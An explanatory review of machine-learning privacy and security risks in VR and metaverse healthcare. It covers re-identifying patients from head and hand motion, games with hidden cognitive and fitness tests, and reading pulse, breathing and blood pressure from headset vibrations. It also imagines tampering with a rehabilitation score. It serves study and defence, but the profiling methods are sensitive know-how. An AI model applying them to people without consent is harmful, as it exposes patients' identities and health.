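# Security and privacy risks of machine learning in virtual-reality and metaverse healthcare

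## Immersive health platforms and where machine learning sits in them

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, which use displays that replace or overlay what the user sees. Virtual reality (VR) replaces the user's surroundings with a computer-generated scene, usually in a headset. Augmented reality (AR) adds images to the user's view of the real world, and in mixed reality the added objects also interact with real ones. Hospitals and clinics use these displays to treat patients, guide operations and train staff. Many of the systems contain machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from data. These models process recordings of the patient's head and hand movements, gaze and heart rate. An outsider who obtains the recordings may learn who a patient is or what illness they have. Someone who alters the recordings or the model may change the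 treatment. A company that holds the recordings lawfully may still use them in ways the patient never agreed to.

An immersive health platform is a system that delivers or supports care through XR, including the headset and its apps, network and servers. A metaverse is a shared, persistent virtual space where people meet as avatars (digital figures that represent them), usually through a headset. Writers on health care use "metaverse" loosely. *Taking modern psychiatry into the metaverse* (Ford, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) treats it as another name for XR, whereas *Digital Healthcare in The Metaverse* (Letafati and Otoum, 2023) describes a combination of technologies that includes wearable sensors, future wireless networks and blockchain. A warning about "metaverse healthcare" may therefore concern only a single patient using a headset.

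### Clinical uses

VR exposure therapy dates from 1995, when Rothbaum and colleagues studied it in college students with a fear of heights. The therapist leads the patient through a virtual version of the feared situation in graded steps. Ford and colleagues count more than 127 clinical studies of VR for anxiety disorders since then, and the reviews they cite found VR exposure about as effective as exposure to the real situation.

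In stroke rehabilitation, patients practise reaching, grasping or walking in game-like tasks. The largest body of evidence is a Cochrane review by Laver and colleagues of 190 randomised trials with 7,188 participants. It found moderate-certainty evidence that VR improves arm function when therapists add it to usual care, according to *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation* (Al Tawil, Mohd Hashim and colleagues, 2026).

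*RelieVRx offers hope for Veterans with chronic pain* (Kansas Office of Veterans Services, 2026) describes an eight-week headset programme for pain that US doctors can prescribe and patients follow at home. The programme, RelieVRx, combines cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness and pain education. Hospitals also use headsets at the bedside. Patients with advanced cancer at an English hospital trust reported less pain after VR sessions, according to *Research at UHSussex shows how virtual reality could improve care* (Rainbird, 2026).

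Surgeons use AR to see a planned route or hidden anatomy overlaid on the patient's body. Such tools dominate the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of authorised devices, *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality in Medical Devices*. The consultancy Exponent (2026) counted 104 entries in December 2025, up from 39 three years earlier, and the FDA updated the list again in June and September 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026). A device can be listed without containing a machine-learning model. Exponent also notes recalls of AR surgical systems over software faults and misaligned images, so a wrong overlay is a known hazard even without an attacker.

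VR equipment has spread faster than its use. By January 2026 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had deployed more than 4,700 headsets at over 170 sites, but the Kansas Office of Veterans Services puts total use at only "more than 10,000 Veteran experiences", or roughly two per headset. In *Health Care Workers’ Perspectives on Virtual Reality in Mental Health*, an interview study at services that already owned VR equipment, only 4 of 16 staff had used it clinically. An older Canadian survey of 1,071 rehabilitation practitioners, cited in *Clinical implementation of virtual reality in neurorehabilitation*, found that 12% regularly used VR or active video games. Meanwhile, the big consumer platforms have shrunk. *元宇宙之死* ("The Death of the Metaverse") (无梦生, 2026) reports that Rec Room closed on 1 June 2026 while it still had millions of monthly users, Holoearth closed on 28 June, and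 Spatial stopped hosting ordinary creators' spaces in July. ENGAGE XR, which sold virtual meeting and training rooms, suspended its shares in September ahead of a planned liquidation. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) reports that Meta decided in March to take its social platform Horizon Worlds off headsets, then within days limited the change to newer worlds.

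The VR health programmes now growing are simpler than those the surveys of 2022 and 2023 imagined, such as Letafati and Otoum's virtual clinics, where nurse avatars would treat patients. VA clinicians have sent out more than 700 home kits with VR goggles and live feedback from body sensors, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *VA program deploys 700+ VR ‘mental wellness’ kits*. The department has also chosen Mynd Immersive, alongside Meta, to take VR therapy to 45 more medical centres, according to the same outlet's *VA to expand virtual reality therapy initiative*. For now, attacks on a single patient's headset, or on the company server behind it, probably matter more than attacks that need a crowded virtual world.

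### A model that adjusts the treatment

A VR exercise can adapt by hand-written rules, such as enlarging the target after three misses. Al Tawil and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of stroke rehabilitation in which a learned model made the adjustments instead. In about 80% of cases, it did so during the session. Eight studies used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. Pooling the results, they found a gain of 7.47 points over control groups on the Fugl-Meyer scale, a 66-point measure of arm and hand function. They also cite a separate analysis of immersive VR in general, which found a gain of 3.04 points. Because the two figures come from different sets of studies, the difference between them does not show how much the learned models add.

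Cui (2025), in *An adaptive hand exoskeleton rehabilitation training system integrating virtual reality*, describes one such system. The patient handles objects in a virtual scene while wearing a motorised hand frame that weighs under 400 grams. Sensors in the frame record movement and muscle activity. The software computes 33 features from these signals and from task performance, including smoothness and range of motion, and a model in the cloud converts them into a score $S_t$ between 0 and 1 at time $t$. The system reduces the motor's help and makes the task harder when the score is above 0.8, and gives more help and simplifies the task when it is below 0.6. It also limits how quickly help and difficulty can change, to avoid sudden jumps.

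Cui tried the system on 24 stroke survivors, in five 20-minute sessions a week for four weeks. Motor assistance fell from 62% to 45%, task success rose from 61% to 82%, and the average Fugl-Meyer score rose by 9.1 points. The trial had no control group, so it cannot separate the system's effect from natural recovery or practice alone. The score is also less reliable than its precision suggests, because the training targets came mostly from straight-line interpolation, with 5% from expert annotation. Still, the trial ran a closed loop with real patients, in which a number computed by a remote model changed how hard a motor pushed on a weakened hand.

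Other models of this kind are not ready for patients. Researchers at the University of East Anglia tried to estimate mental workload from pupil size and blinking in 84 people who did memory tasks in a headset. The best models were right 74 to 88% of the time for healthy participants but only 58 to 65% for people with chronic pain, according to ICT&health's *Eye tracking could make VR pain therapy more personal*. Researchers have tested most attacks on healthy volunteers with consumer headsets, so those results may not hold for patients either.

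### One session, four layers

*Beyond the Headset* (Anjum and Mahmud, 2026) divides an XR system into four layers: user, device, network and cloud. A sixty-year-old man, five months after a stroke, might practise gripping virtual cups at home for twenty minutes, wearing a headset with eye tracking and a hand frame with Cui's sensors.

The user layer is his body and the sensors that monitor it. The eye tracker records his pupil position 120 to 250 times a second, or at least 144,000 readings over the session. Electrodes on 16 channels sample his muscle activity 1,000 times a second, producing about 19 million values in all. The motion sensor in the hand frame takes 100 readings a second. Anjum and Mahmud give no rate for head and hand tracking, and it varies with the headset. The microphone picks up his spoken commands and, unless the app restricts it, anything else said in the room. Each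 signal is time-stamped and sent to the device without being interpreted at this layer.

At the device layer, the headset combines data from its motion sensors, optical trackers and depth camera into a single pose, with three coordinates for position and three for rotation. One common method, the Kalman filter, predicts the next pose from the last one and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Another maps the room while locating the headset within it, so the device may store the layout of the patient's home as well as his movements. A gesture-recognition model uses the stream of poses to determine whether his fingers have closed around the cup. The app then draws the next frame and sends any touch effects to the hardware.

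All of this depends on the headset's operating system, and clinics do not control how long the maker supports it. Meta will issue the last system release for its Quest 2 and Quest Pro headsets in early 2027 and provide security patches only until the end of that year, according to *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year* (Luna, 2026).

The network layer carries data out and brings commands back. In the design that Anjum and Mahmud describe, the headset and the server prove their identities to each other and then open an encrypted link. Position data travels first, followed by video and logs. A nearby server may run quick checks on the way. *Towards a Closed-Loop Bioengineering Framework for Immersive VR-Based Telerehabilitation* describes one such check, in which a model combines smoothness of movement, reaction times and body signals to estimate whether the patient needs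 a rest. Speed matters in this layer. In Cui's loop, the median delay from sensor to motor was 38 milliseconds, and the round trip to the cloud took about half of that.

The cloud layer holds the scoring model that sets the man's motor assistance and task difficulty. Other models may search his sessions for unusual gait or signs of stress, and the platform keeps the records so that they can be compared over years. The cloud may also coordinate federated learning, in which several clinics train one model without pooling their raw records, and it distributes software updates to every headset. Anjum and Mahmud describe the data as anonymised when it reaches the cloud, but deleting a name does not make a movement record anonymous, because the movement can itself identify the person. The system they describe is also better protected than many clinical deployments, which lack encryption or any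 means of managing consent, according to a review they cite.

### What an attacker wants, and from where

Security engineers commonly set three goals for a system like this one. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the man's data. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data, the model or the display without permission. Availability means that the system works when he needs it. *Cybersecurity and Privacy Issues in Extended Reality Health Care Applications* (Lake, Mc Kittrick and colleagues, 2024) pairs confidentiality with the threat of information disclosure, integrity with tampering, and availability with denial of service.

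Confidentiality gets most of the attention in ordinary medical records, but in a closed loop, data integrity can also affect the patient's physical safety. If someone forced the man's score up to 0.9 while he was struggling, the motor would withdraw its help, the task would get harder, and the log would show him doing well. This scenario is based on how Cui's controller works, not on a recorded incident. Lake and colleagues found no clinical test of any threat or defence in the 29 studies they reviewed.

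How much an attacker can do depends partly on access to the platform. Anjum and Mahmud grade attacks by the credentials they require, from none, to an ordinary user's login, to administrator rights or a way past biometric checks, and they judge that most attacks that spy on XR users need little privilege. Access to the model is separate from access to the platform. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including the numerical weights learned in training, and can calculate exactly how a change in the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs and must learn by trial and error. The man at home has black-box access to the scoring model, since he can move differently and watch the difficulty change. The company that hosts the model has white-box access, and so does every clinic that receives a copy during federated learning.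 If the model runs on the headset, anyone able to extract the file has white-box access too.

People usually picture the attacker as a criminal outside the clinic who wants to sell records or hold a service to ransom. This person starts with no credentials and has to steal a login, find a flaw or get onto the same local network as the headset. An insider, such as a technician or a therapist, already has a valid login, so the system may not flag what they read.

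Network encryption does little to protect data from the businesses that run the platform, because they operate the ends of the encrypted link. An app's developer can read any sensor stream the headset lets the app access, and Anjum and Mahmud point out that a harmless-looking app is enough to collect detailed motion or gaze data. The headset maker controls the operating system beneath every app, and Lake and colleagues cite concerns that sensor data from clinical use could reach manufacturers such as Meta, or social media companies. A cloud provider stores the records and runs the models. Letafati and Otoum write of "curious servers", a standard term for servers that do their job correctly while their operator tries to learn more from the data than the job requires. None of these parties has to break in to get the data, and whether they count as attackers depends on what the patient agreed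 to and how they use the data.

Another user needs even less access. If the man joins a group exercise class in a shared virtual room, the platform has to send his avatar's movements to every other participant so they can see him move. A stranger in that class can't access his records, his gaze data or the scoring model, but can see his avatar and receives the position data that drives it.

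## Recognising a patient from movement

A patient who joins a group exercise class can change his avatar and username before the next one, but the new avatar will still show a stranger his height, reach and way of moving. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of motion privacy, note that an observer without the position data can film the avatar and estimate its joint positions from the video, although the result is often poorer. Anyone can also look for old recordings in public datasets or on game leaderboards. Researchers have studied recognition more than any other misuse of motion data, including health inference, and the method of recognition is much the same whoever holds the recording.

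### From positions to a name

A headset and two hand controllers produce 21 numbers per frame: three for the position of each device and, in the usual format, four for its rotation. Some of this describes the room rather than the person, such as where he stood and which way he faced. Most systems therefore recompute the hand positions relative to the head and rotate the scene so that he always faces forward. Many also replace each position $p_t$ in frame $t$ with the change since the previous frame,

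$$v_t = p_t - p_{t-1},$$

which keeps the movement and drops fixed offsets. Taking differences again gives acceleration.

The software then cuts the recording into windows of one to about thirty seconds. It can summarise each window by the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each of the 21 streams, which gives 105 features. Alternatively, it can feed the frames in order to a sequence model, a neural network that finds its own patterns in them.

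Matching requires enrolment, meaning that the operator already holds some motion data from each candidate. A classification model has one output per enrolled person and computes a probability for each. Single windows are noisy, so a system may add up the evidence from $n$ windows $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and choose the person $u$ with the highest total:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_u \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(u \mid x_i).$$

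Others take a majority vote over the windows. Either way, a classification model needs retraining whenever someone new enrols, and it always assigns the recording to one of the enrolled people, even when it came from someone who isn't enrolled.

Similarity learning avoids the need to retrain the network for each new person. The network turns each window of movement data into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. The system then identifies the person in an unknown recording by finding the nearest stored embeddings. Rack, Kobs and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning*, showed that such a model can enrol new people straight away. To enrol a new patient, a clinic would store a few minutes of their movement.

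### The study of 50,000 players

The largest early experiment, *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video*, covered 511 people. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) covered 55,541. Its data came from BeatLeader, an add-on for the game Beat Saber, in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. The add-on uploads a full recording of head and hand movement with each score so that other players can check that the score is genuine. BeatLeader's administrators supplied about 2.7 million of these recordings, from players in more than 40 countries.

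For each player, Nair and colleagues used 150 training samples, which added up to five minutes of motion. Each sample covered the second before and the second after the player hit a block. Each second gave 105 features, and another 22 described the block and the cut. The classifier used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A single model for all players would have needed nearly 4 terabytes of memory, so they trained ten models, each on a tenth of the players, then reshuffled the players and trained ten more. They added five models for players whom the first twenty tended to confuse.

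Tests of the system used separate sessions, nearly always from a different day. It identified the right player 48.45% of the time from two seconds of motion, 73.20% from ten seconds and 94.33% from 100 seconds.

Body size partly explains how the system recognises people. The eight most important features mostly reflect height and arm length, and Nair and colleagues estimate that they carry about 12 bits of information, enough in principle to tell some 4,000 people apart. But movement accounted for about 74% of the model's information gain. Practice also mattered. The system recognised more than 99.5% of players who had uploaded at least 100 recordings, and did significantly worse on those with five or fewer. A patient using a headset for the first time may therefore be harder to recognise than a keen gamer.

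The test also suited the method unusually well, because everyone did the same fast, repetitive task and some of the features exist only in Beat Saber.

### The 2026 benchmark

*Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, April 2026) compares eight kinds of model on "Who is Alyx", a public dataset of 71 people playing Half-Life: Alyx for about 45 minutes on each of two days. This game is less regimented, and players walk around, pick things up, reload weapons and solve puzzles in no fixed order. The models trained on the first session and had to recognise the same people in the second, which used different chapters of the game.

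The main score was mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of windows and $r_i$ is the place of the right person in the model's ranked list for window $i$. A model that always puts the right person first scores 1, and one that always puts them second scores 0.5.

Three models did best: a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in the frames; a temporal convolutional network, which compares frames spaced further apart to cover longer stretches; and S4D, which keeps a compact running summary of the recording. The transformer, the design behind most chatbots, came last, probably because 71 people provide too little training data. Acceleration worked better than position for every model.

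Frizzo and colleagues present these cross-session results as curves rather than as a single accuracy figure. For comparison, *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion* (Wang, 2026) lists 90% accuracy for an earlier convolutional network on the same 71 players, but its table does not separate same-day tests from later ones.

The temporal convolutional network has only 1.4 million parameters, and Frizzo and colleagues consider it practical for a standalone headset. An app could then recognise its user without sending motion data to a server. The researchers also suggest that the game's hand movements resemble those in health care. The resemblance is plausible for a surgeon in training but much less so for someone practising their grip after a stroke.

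### What an accuracy figure means

None of these percentages means much without the number of candidates. Ibragimov and colleagues give the example of a system that is right half the time. With two candidates, that is a coin toss. With 55,000, a random guess would be right about 0.0018% of the time. Dividing accuracy $a$ by the chance rate $1/N$, where $N$ is now the number of candidates, gives the improvement over guessing:

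$$L = \frac{a}{1/N} = aN.$$

At 50% accuracy, $L = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ for two people and 27,500 for 55,000. The ratio can never exceed $N$, so a flawless system with 17 candidates gets a ratio of only 17. This means the ratio can't rank studies of different sizes either. Testing the same people and method with different numbers of candidates is more useful. When Wang did this with people assembling toy structures in VR, accuracy on one task fell from 98% with 24 people to 95% with 48 and 93% with 100.

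*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest in size to a clinic with 200 patients. Its 183 participants attended weekly university classes in VR, mostly group discussions and building activities. The researchers assumed that an attacker sees only the data any other participant's headset receives. They also estimated how well their identification model would have done with only 30 candidates.

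| Recording to recognise | Accuracy, 183 candidates | Accuracy, 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 minutes from a later week | 49.18% | 68.19% |
| Two full sessions from later weeks | 77.60% | 87.09% |
| About 5 minutes from a session partly used in training | 71.70% | 87.00% |
| About 5 minutes from each of eight such sessions | 100% | 100% |

A random guess among 200 patients is right 0.5% of the time. If patients were as recognisable as these students, five minutes of movement recorded in a later week would identify a little under half of them, and two full sessions would identify roughly three-quarters. Someone who knows that a recording comes from one of the clinic's 30 stroke patients can also rule out everyone else. Narrowing the candidates in this way raised accuracy for the students from 49% to 68% with the same model.

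The risk comes from people who receive recordings under code numbers and also have access to named ones, such as an employee of the app's developer or a research partner who once worked on the ward. The clinic has no need to recognise patients from their movement, since it already knows who they are.

### Linking a therapy recording to a gaming account

Suppose the clinic shares its therapy recordings with the names removed, and one patient also posts Beat Saber scores under a username that his friends know. An attacker could download the public replays, enrol every account, convert the therapy recording to the same format and look for the nearest match. This would be close to what Nair and colleagues did if the therapy also used Beat Saber, which it usually will not.

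Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, measured how well a model identifies people by their movement when the activity changes. They recorded 49 people in two rhythm games, two shooting games and a virtual conversation, then tested a similarity-learning model on 17 of them who were not in its training data. From a single window of motion, the model was right 83.1% of the time when the stored and new motion came from the same application, and 18.0% when they came from different applications. Guessing would give about 6%. Ten minutes of observation raised the two figures to 100% and 30.8%. Among pairs of different applications, only the two shooting games, which require similar movements, exceeded 50%.

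Even these results may be generous, since each person played everything in a single visit and wore the same headset throughout. (Frizzo and colleagues cite the study for a cross-application accuracy of 78.5%. That figure comes from a test in which the stored data included the same application.)

The "three times better than chance" result for 17 people cannot be applied to 55,000 gaming accounts, because the ratio does not carry over from one group size to another, and Schach and colleagues did not test a group anywhere near that large. Most patients will also not have an account. If 10 patients out of 200 do, a classification model will still match all 200 recordings to accounts, and at least 190 of the matches will be wrong. A similarity model can reject matches that are too distant, but only if someone has found a cut-off that works across applications.

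For now, the attack seems more likely to produce a shortlist than a name. In the test by Schach and colleagues, the top three candidates included the right person 56.0% of the time across applications, after ten minutes. A shortlist can be enough to identify a patient when an attacker has other details. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2023) cite the finding that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the 1990 US census. A therapy file that lists age, sex and home town would help an attacker in the same way. In the journal version of their study, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) call the present risk limited but expect it to grow rapidly as models get better at handling unfamiliar activities.

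### Months, illness and recovery

People become harder to recognise from movement as time passes. Miller and colleagues trained their 2024 model on one week of classes and tested it on another. They estimated that its score fell from 86% after one week to 74% after seven. This score is roughly the chance that the model ranks the right person above one randomly chosen other, so it does not depend on the number of candidates, and guessing gives 50%. Their 2023 analysis of 232 people from the same classes used an older type of model, which recognised 67.15% of them within a session but only 31.68% in later weeks.

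There is less evidence for longer periods. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment on ball throwing in which a delay of a few days did not affect accuracy, but accuracy dropped after 7 to 18 months. Frizzo and colleagues cite a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. Changing to another headset can also make a person harder to recognise. An old therapy recording therefore becomes less useful to an attacker over time, but nothing suggests that it becomes harmless after a year.

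A course of treatment also produces data from several sessions, which works best for recognising a patient. In the 2023 analysis, one minute of training data from each of four sessions worked better than thirty minutes from each of two, presumably because it is easier to tell which habits persist when there are more sessions to compare. A patient who attends weekly for three months produces data from about a dozen sessions.

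None of these headset studies recruited patients, and Anjum and Mahmud found few XR security experiments in a clinical test setting. The nearest evidence comes from other sensors. In *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026) describe a study that re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw wearable motion-sensor data. They also describe related work suggesting that as few as ten steps may identify someone. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy*, a review of re-identification in clinical AI research, reports high re-identification accuracy from small fragments of fitness-tracker data.

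Some clinical researchers already take precautions. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson’s disease* trimmed its recordings of patients turning round to a few seconds, leaving out full cycles of straight-ahead walking, to reduce the chance that patients could be identified by their gait. This precaution does not establish how recognisable the patients were.

Illness could make a patient easier or harder to identify from movement. A pronounced limp or tremor might make him stand out among thousands of healthy gamers but do little to distinguish him from others on the same ward. Recovery should make old recordings less useful, because movement probably changed more in four weeks for the stroke survivors in Cui's trial than it does in a term for most students. Symptoms that vary from day to day would also make recordings harder to match. Arm length and standing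 height stay the same throughout, but a patient who exercises in a chair does not reveal how tall he is. Someone would have to record patients over a full course of treatment to find out which of these effects is strongest.

### Movement as a login

The same technique can keep strangers out. *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* distinguishes identification, which picks one person from a set, from authentication, which needs strong evidence that a user is who they claim to be. A login compares the current embedding $e_{\text{now}}$ with the one stored for the claimed user and accepts if the distance is small enough:

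$$d(e_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{stored}}) \le \tau.$$

A lower threshold $\tau$ stops more impostors but locks out the real user more often. A continuous login repeats the check during the session, so it can detect when somebody else puts on the headset.

PINs work poorly in VR. *Behavioral Biometrics in VR* notes that bystanders can watch the user type, that people share codes, and that typing interrupts the experience, especially if the system asks for the code repeatedly. A stroke patient with a weak hand may struggle to type at all. A movement login could also let a home exercise programme check that the patient, rather than a relative, did the exercises.

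Some designs require a set gesture. In *Motion Passwords* (Rack, Schach and colleagues, 2024), users write a password in the air, so an impostor must know the password and imitate how its owner writes it.

Repeated checks demand very low error rates. Frizzo and colleagues cite a system tested across three headset models with equal error rates of 1.38% to 7.78%, the equal error rate being the point at which a login wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often. As a rough illustration, take the better figure, one check a minute and errors that are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false rejection in a twenty-minute session is then

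$$1-(1-0.0138)^{20} \approx 0.24.$$

At 7.78% it would be about 80%. Real errors cluster, and a system can average several checks before it acts, but a patient whose movement is changing would probably do worse than a healthy volunteer. If the system asks for a PIN after a rejection, an impostor with a stolen PIN can fail the movement check and still get in.

Imitating someone's movements seems to be a weak attack. Olade, Fleming and Liang built a movement-based system and tested it on 15 participants (*BioMove*, 2020). Miller and colleagues (2023) report that attackers who knew how the system worked and could watch their target still failed to fool it by copying the target's movements.

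An attacker who has the patient's motion data and controls the software that passes positions to the app could replay the patient's real movements from an earlier session. A plain replay would fail if the app required a new movement each time, such as reaching for a target in a random place. The attacker would then have to generate suitable movements in the patient's style. Wang has shown that software can compute plausible new motion by averaging recordings of two people, although a recognition model misidentified the result as one of the two originals in at most 6.9% of cases. Wang generated the motion to enlarge datasets rather than to forge anyone's movements, so this result is weak evidence of how well a deliberate forgery would work.

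A patient can't replace his arm length or habits the way he can replace a stolen PIN. A clinic that adopts movement login also has to store a movement profile for every patient. Anyone who copies those profiles can use them to look for the same people in other recordings of the same exercise, unless the platform masks the motion before sharing it.

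## Inferring illness and mental state from headset sensors

A model might estimate a patient's health from the movement profiles a clinic stores for login. Lake and colleagues rank this kind of health inference as the most significant threat to VR in health care. Yet of the 62 papers on motion-data attacks that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 49 cover recognition, while only 8 cover health or vital signs and 7 cover mental states such as stress and attention.

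### The same model with different labels

A recognition model learns from pairs, each made up of a window of motion $x_i$ and the name $u_i$ of the person who produced it. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the correct names as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$L_{\text{name}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(u_i \mid x_i).$$

To build a health model, a developer replaces each name with a health label $h_i$, for example 1 for people with a tremor and 0 for everyone else:

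$$L_{\text{health}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(h_i \mid x_i).$$

Ibragimov and colleagues point out that the same motion data and learning method can often be used both to identify users and to infer their mental state. In *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Wen and Miller (2025) looked for confusion and hesitation using the 105 features that had been used to identify Beat Saber players.

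A fair test of a model that infers illness uses people whose recordings were not in the training data. If the same people appear in training and testing, the model can recognise a person and repeat the label it learned for them, without having learned anything about the illness. Models built to recognise individuals, by contrast, must be trained and tested on the same people.

Health labels are harder to get than names, because a user account comes with a name, but somebody has to examine or question the user to find out whether they are ill. Clinics have already done this and can match recordings to diagnoses, so their archives are unusually good training material, both for tools that help doctors and for tools that profile people without their knowledge.

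Research on facial vibration has proposed the same technique for both health monitoring and attacks. In June 2023, *Passive Vital Sign Monitoring via Facial Vibrations Leveraging AR/VR Headsets* (2023) proposed reading breathing and pulse from a headset's motion sensors for telemedicine and personalised care. Five months later, *FaceReader* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presented the same idea as an attack. Several of the same researchers then returned to health monitoring in *Passive Vital Sign Monitoring via Facial Vibrations Extracted from AR/VR Vibration Sensing* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The calculation is the same whether it is used for a monitoring service or an attack, and the two differ in whether the wearer agreed and who receives the result.

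### A game with hidden medical tests

In *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (2022), Nair, Garrido and colleagues built a VR escape room in which many puzzles doubled as tests of the player. Fifty people played it for 10 to 20 minutes. They knew the game collected personal data but not which data, and afterwards none of them could name more than three of the roughly 25 attributes it measured.

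People with red-green colour blindness could not solve one of the puzzles. Players had to squat in another room, and the software rated anyone who lowered themselves by less than a quarter of their height as unfit. Other puzzles reproduced parts of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short screening test of memory, attention, language and orientation. Researchers have studied cognitive tests to help diagnose dementia, autism, attention disorders and post-traumatic stress, although a MoCA score alone is not enough to diagnose any of them.

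To check the hidden test, the researchers also gave every player the MoCA on paper, half of them before the game and half after. The two total scores were within two points of each other for 94% of players, and the two tests agreed perfectly on who passed overall. Delayed recall scores matched only 60% of the time. College students were over-represented among the players, and few of them would be likely to fail a test designed to detect cognitive decline, so the perfect agreement on passes is weak evidence of how the game would perform with patients.

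The reported 100% accuracy for disability is weaker still. Only one physical and three mental disabilities occurred among the 50 players, so a program that labeled everyone as free of disability would have been right at least 92% of the time. Nair and colleagues also trained and tested the model on different people, so when they tested it on the one player with a physical disability, its training data contained no other example.

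Researchers ran parts of the game by hand, noting spoken answers and triggering animations, but an attacker could automate these steps. The game's developer has the most access to the results. According to Nair and colleagues, another player in the same virtual space could learn much of the same information, including colour blindness, fitness and the MoCA score. For example, a stranger in a group exercise class can see how far the patient squats.

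The method is easier to apply in a clinic than the accuracy figures are. Developers of rehabilitation games already choose tasks that ask patients to crouch, reach and remember things, so they would not need to disguise a test as a puzzle.

### What an ordinary game reveals

Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, looked for the same kind of information in a game not designed to extract it. They surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their health, background and habits, and downloaded the players' public recordings. For each attribute, they trained a model on the first 1,024 frames of up to 100 recordings per player, which is 7 to 17 seconds of each recording, depending on the headset. The model classified each recording separately and averaged the results. The test groups contained equal numbers of people with and without the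 attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attribute | Accuracy, escape room | Accuracy, Beat Saber |
|---|---|---|
| Colour blindness | 100% | 52% |
| Physical fitness | 86% | 55% |
| Reaction time | 88% | 60% |
| Mental disability or condition | 100% (3 cases) | 63% |
| Physical disability or condition | 100% (1 case) | 62% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the escape-room groups were not balanced and some of the labels differ. The difference for colour blindness is still clear, since Beat Saber movements predicted it no better than chance and a puzzle designed to detect it revealed it immediately. Beat Saber movements also did not predict fitness significantly better than chance. An app that can choose what the patient does is therefore a greater risk than one that only records.

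The disability results beat chance, but from a single recording the model was right only 53% of the time for mental conditions and 55% for physical ones. The labels are also vague. The survey asked whether players had ever been diagnosed with a disability "or other" health condition, which groups a brief depression ten years ago with a severe current illness. The players' answers were self-reported and unverified.

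The model may have detected age or headset type rather than ill health. It could tell older players from younger ones 78% of the time and distinguish headset types 77% of the time, and either might correlate with a diagnosis. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that hidden correlations could explain some of their results. They also doubt whether novices, who move less consistently, would be as easy to profile. Most patients are novices, although a patient with a movement disorder may reveal more than a gamer who once had a diagnosis.

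### Breathing, pulse and blood pressure

A headset presses against the face, so its motion sensors pick up vibrations much smaller than a turn of the head. Breathing widens and narrows the nasal passages, and each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels of the face. FaceReader, an app that uses both effects, records the motion sensors up to 1,000 times a second. One filter keeps frequencies between 0.1 and 0.5 hertz, or 6 to 30 breaths a minute, and another keeps 0.8 to 3 hertz, or 48 to 180 heartbeats a minute. A third filter reduces the effect of body movement.

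A recurrent neural network, which processes a signal in order and retains information from earlier steps, reconstructs the wave that a chest belt or optical pulse sensor would have recorded. The rhythm of this wave gives the breathing or heart rate. An attacker can train the network entirely on other people's data, so they need no medical readings from the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 13 people with a Meta Quest, 11 with an HTC Vive Pro Eye, and 10 with a phone in a cardboard holder. On the Quest, they report errors below 0.62 breaths and 0.92 heartbeats a minute. The largest reported errors were 1.50 breaths a minute, with the cardboard holder, and 3.62 heartbeats a minute, with the Vive. On the Quest, the raw vibrations differed from the true heartbeat wave by about 28 on the paper's error scale, and the network reduced this to under 3.5 without any data from the person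 being measured.

These tests involved little movement. Participants sat or stood watching a video for a minute, browsed a web page with controllers, or walked two metres. The walk took about three seconds, which is less than one full breath at a normal resting rate. These conditions are reasonably close to seated exposure therapy for a fear of heights, but not to practising arm movements after a stroke. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes similar results from the Quest's sensors and notes that nobody has tested the technique on lightweight glasses during everyday movement.

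Zhang and colleagues also estimated body fat in 10 people, with errors of 4.4 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the headset and the signal. The participants' body fat, measured with a consumer scale, ranged from 7.8% to 28.9%, so guessing the midpoint for everyone would have been off by at most 10.6 points. The body fat result is much weaker evidence than the pulse and breathing results.

*BPSniff* (Ye, Mahdad and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to blood pressure. The head recoils slightly with each heartbeat, and the shape of this movement depends partly on the pressure in the arteries. One neural network reconstructs the blood flow from the headset's vibrations, and a second uses this to estimate the pressure. In experiments with 37 people and two headset models, including an eight-week study, the mean error was 1.75 mmHg for systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading)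 and 1.34 mmHg for diastolic. Ye and colleagues compare these errors with a limit of 5 mmHg for commercial monitors. A low average could still hide large errors in the few people with very high blood pressure, whose readings matter most to a doctor or an insurer.

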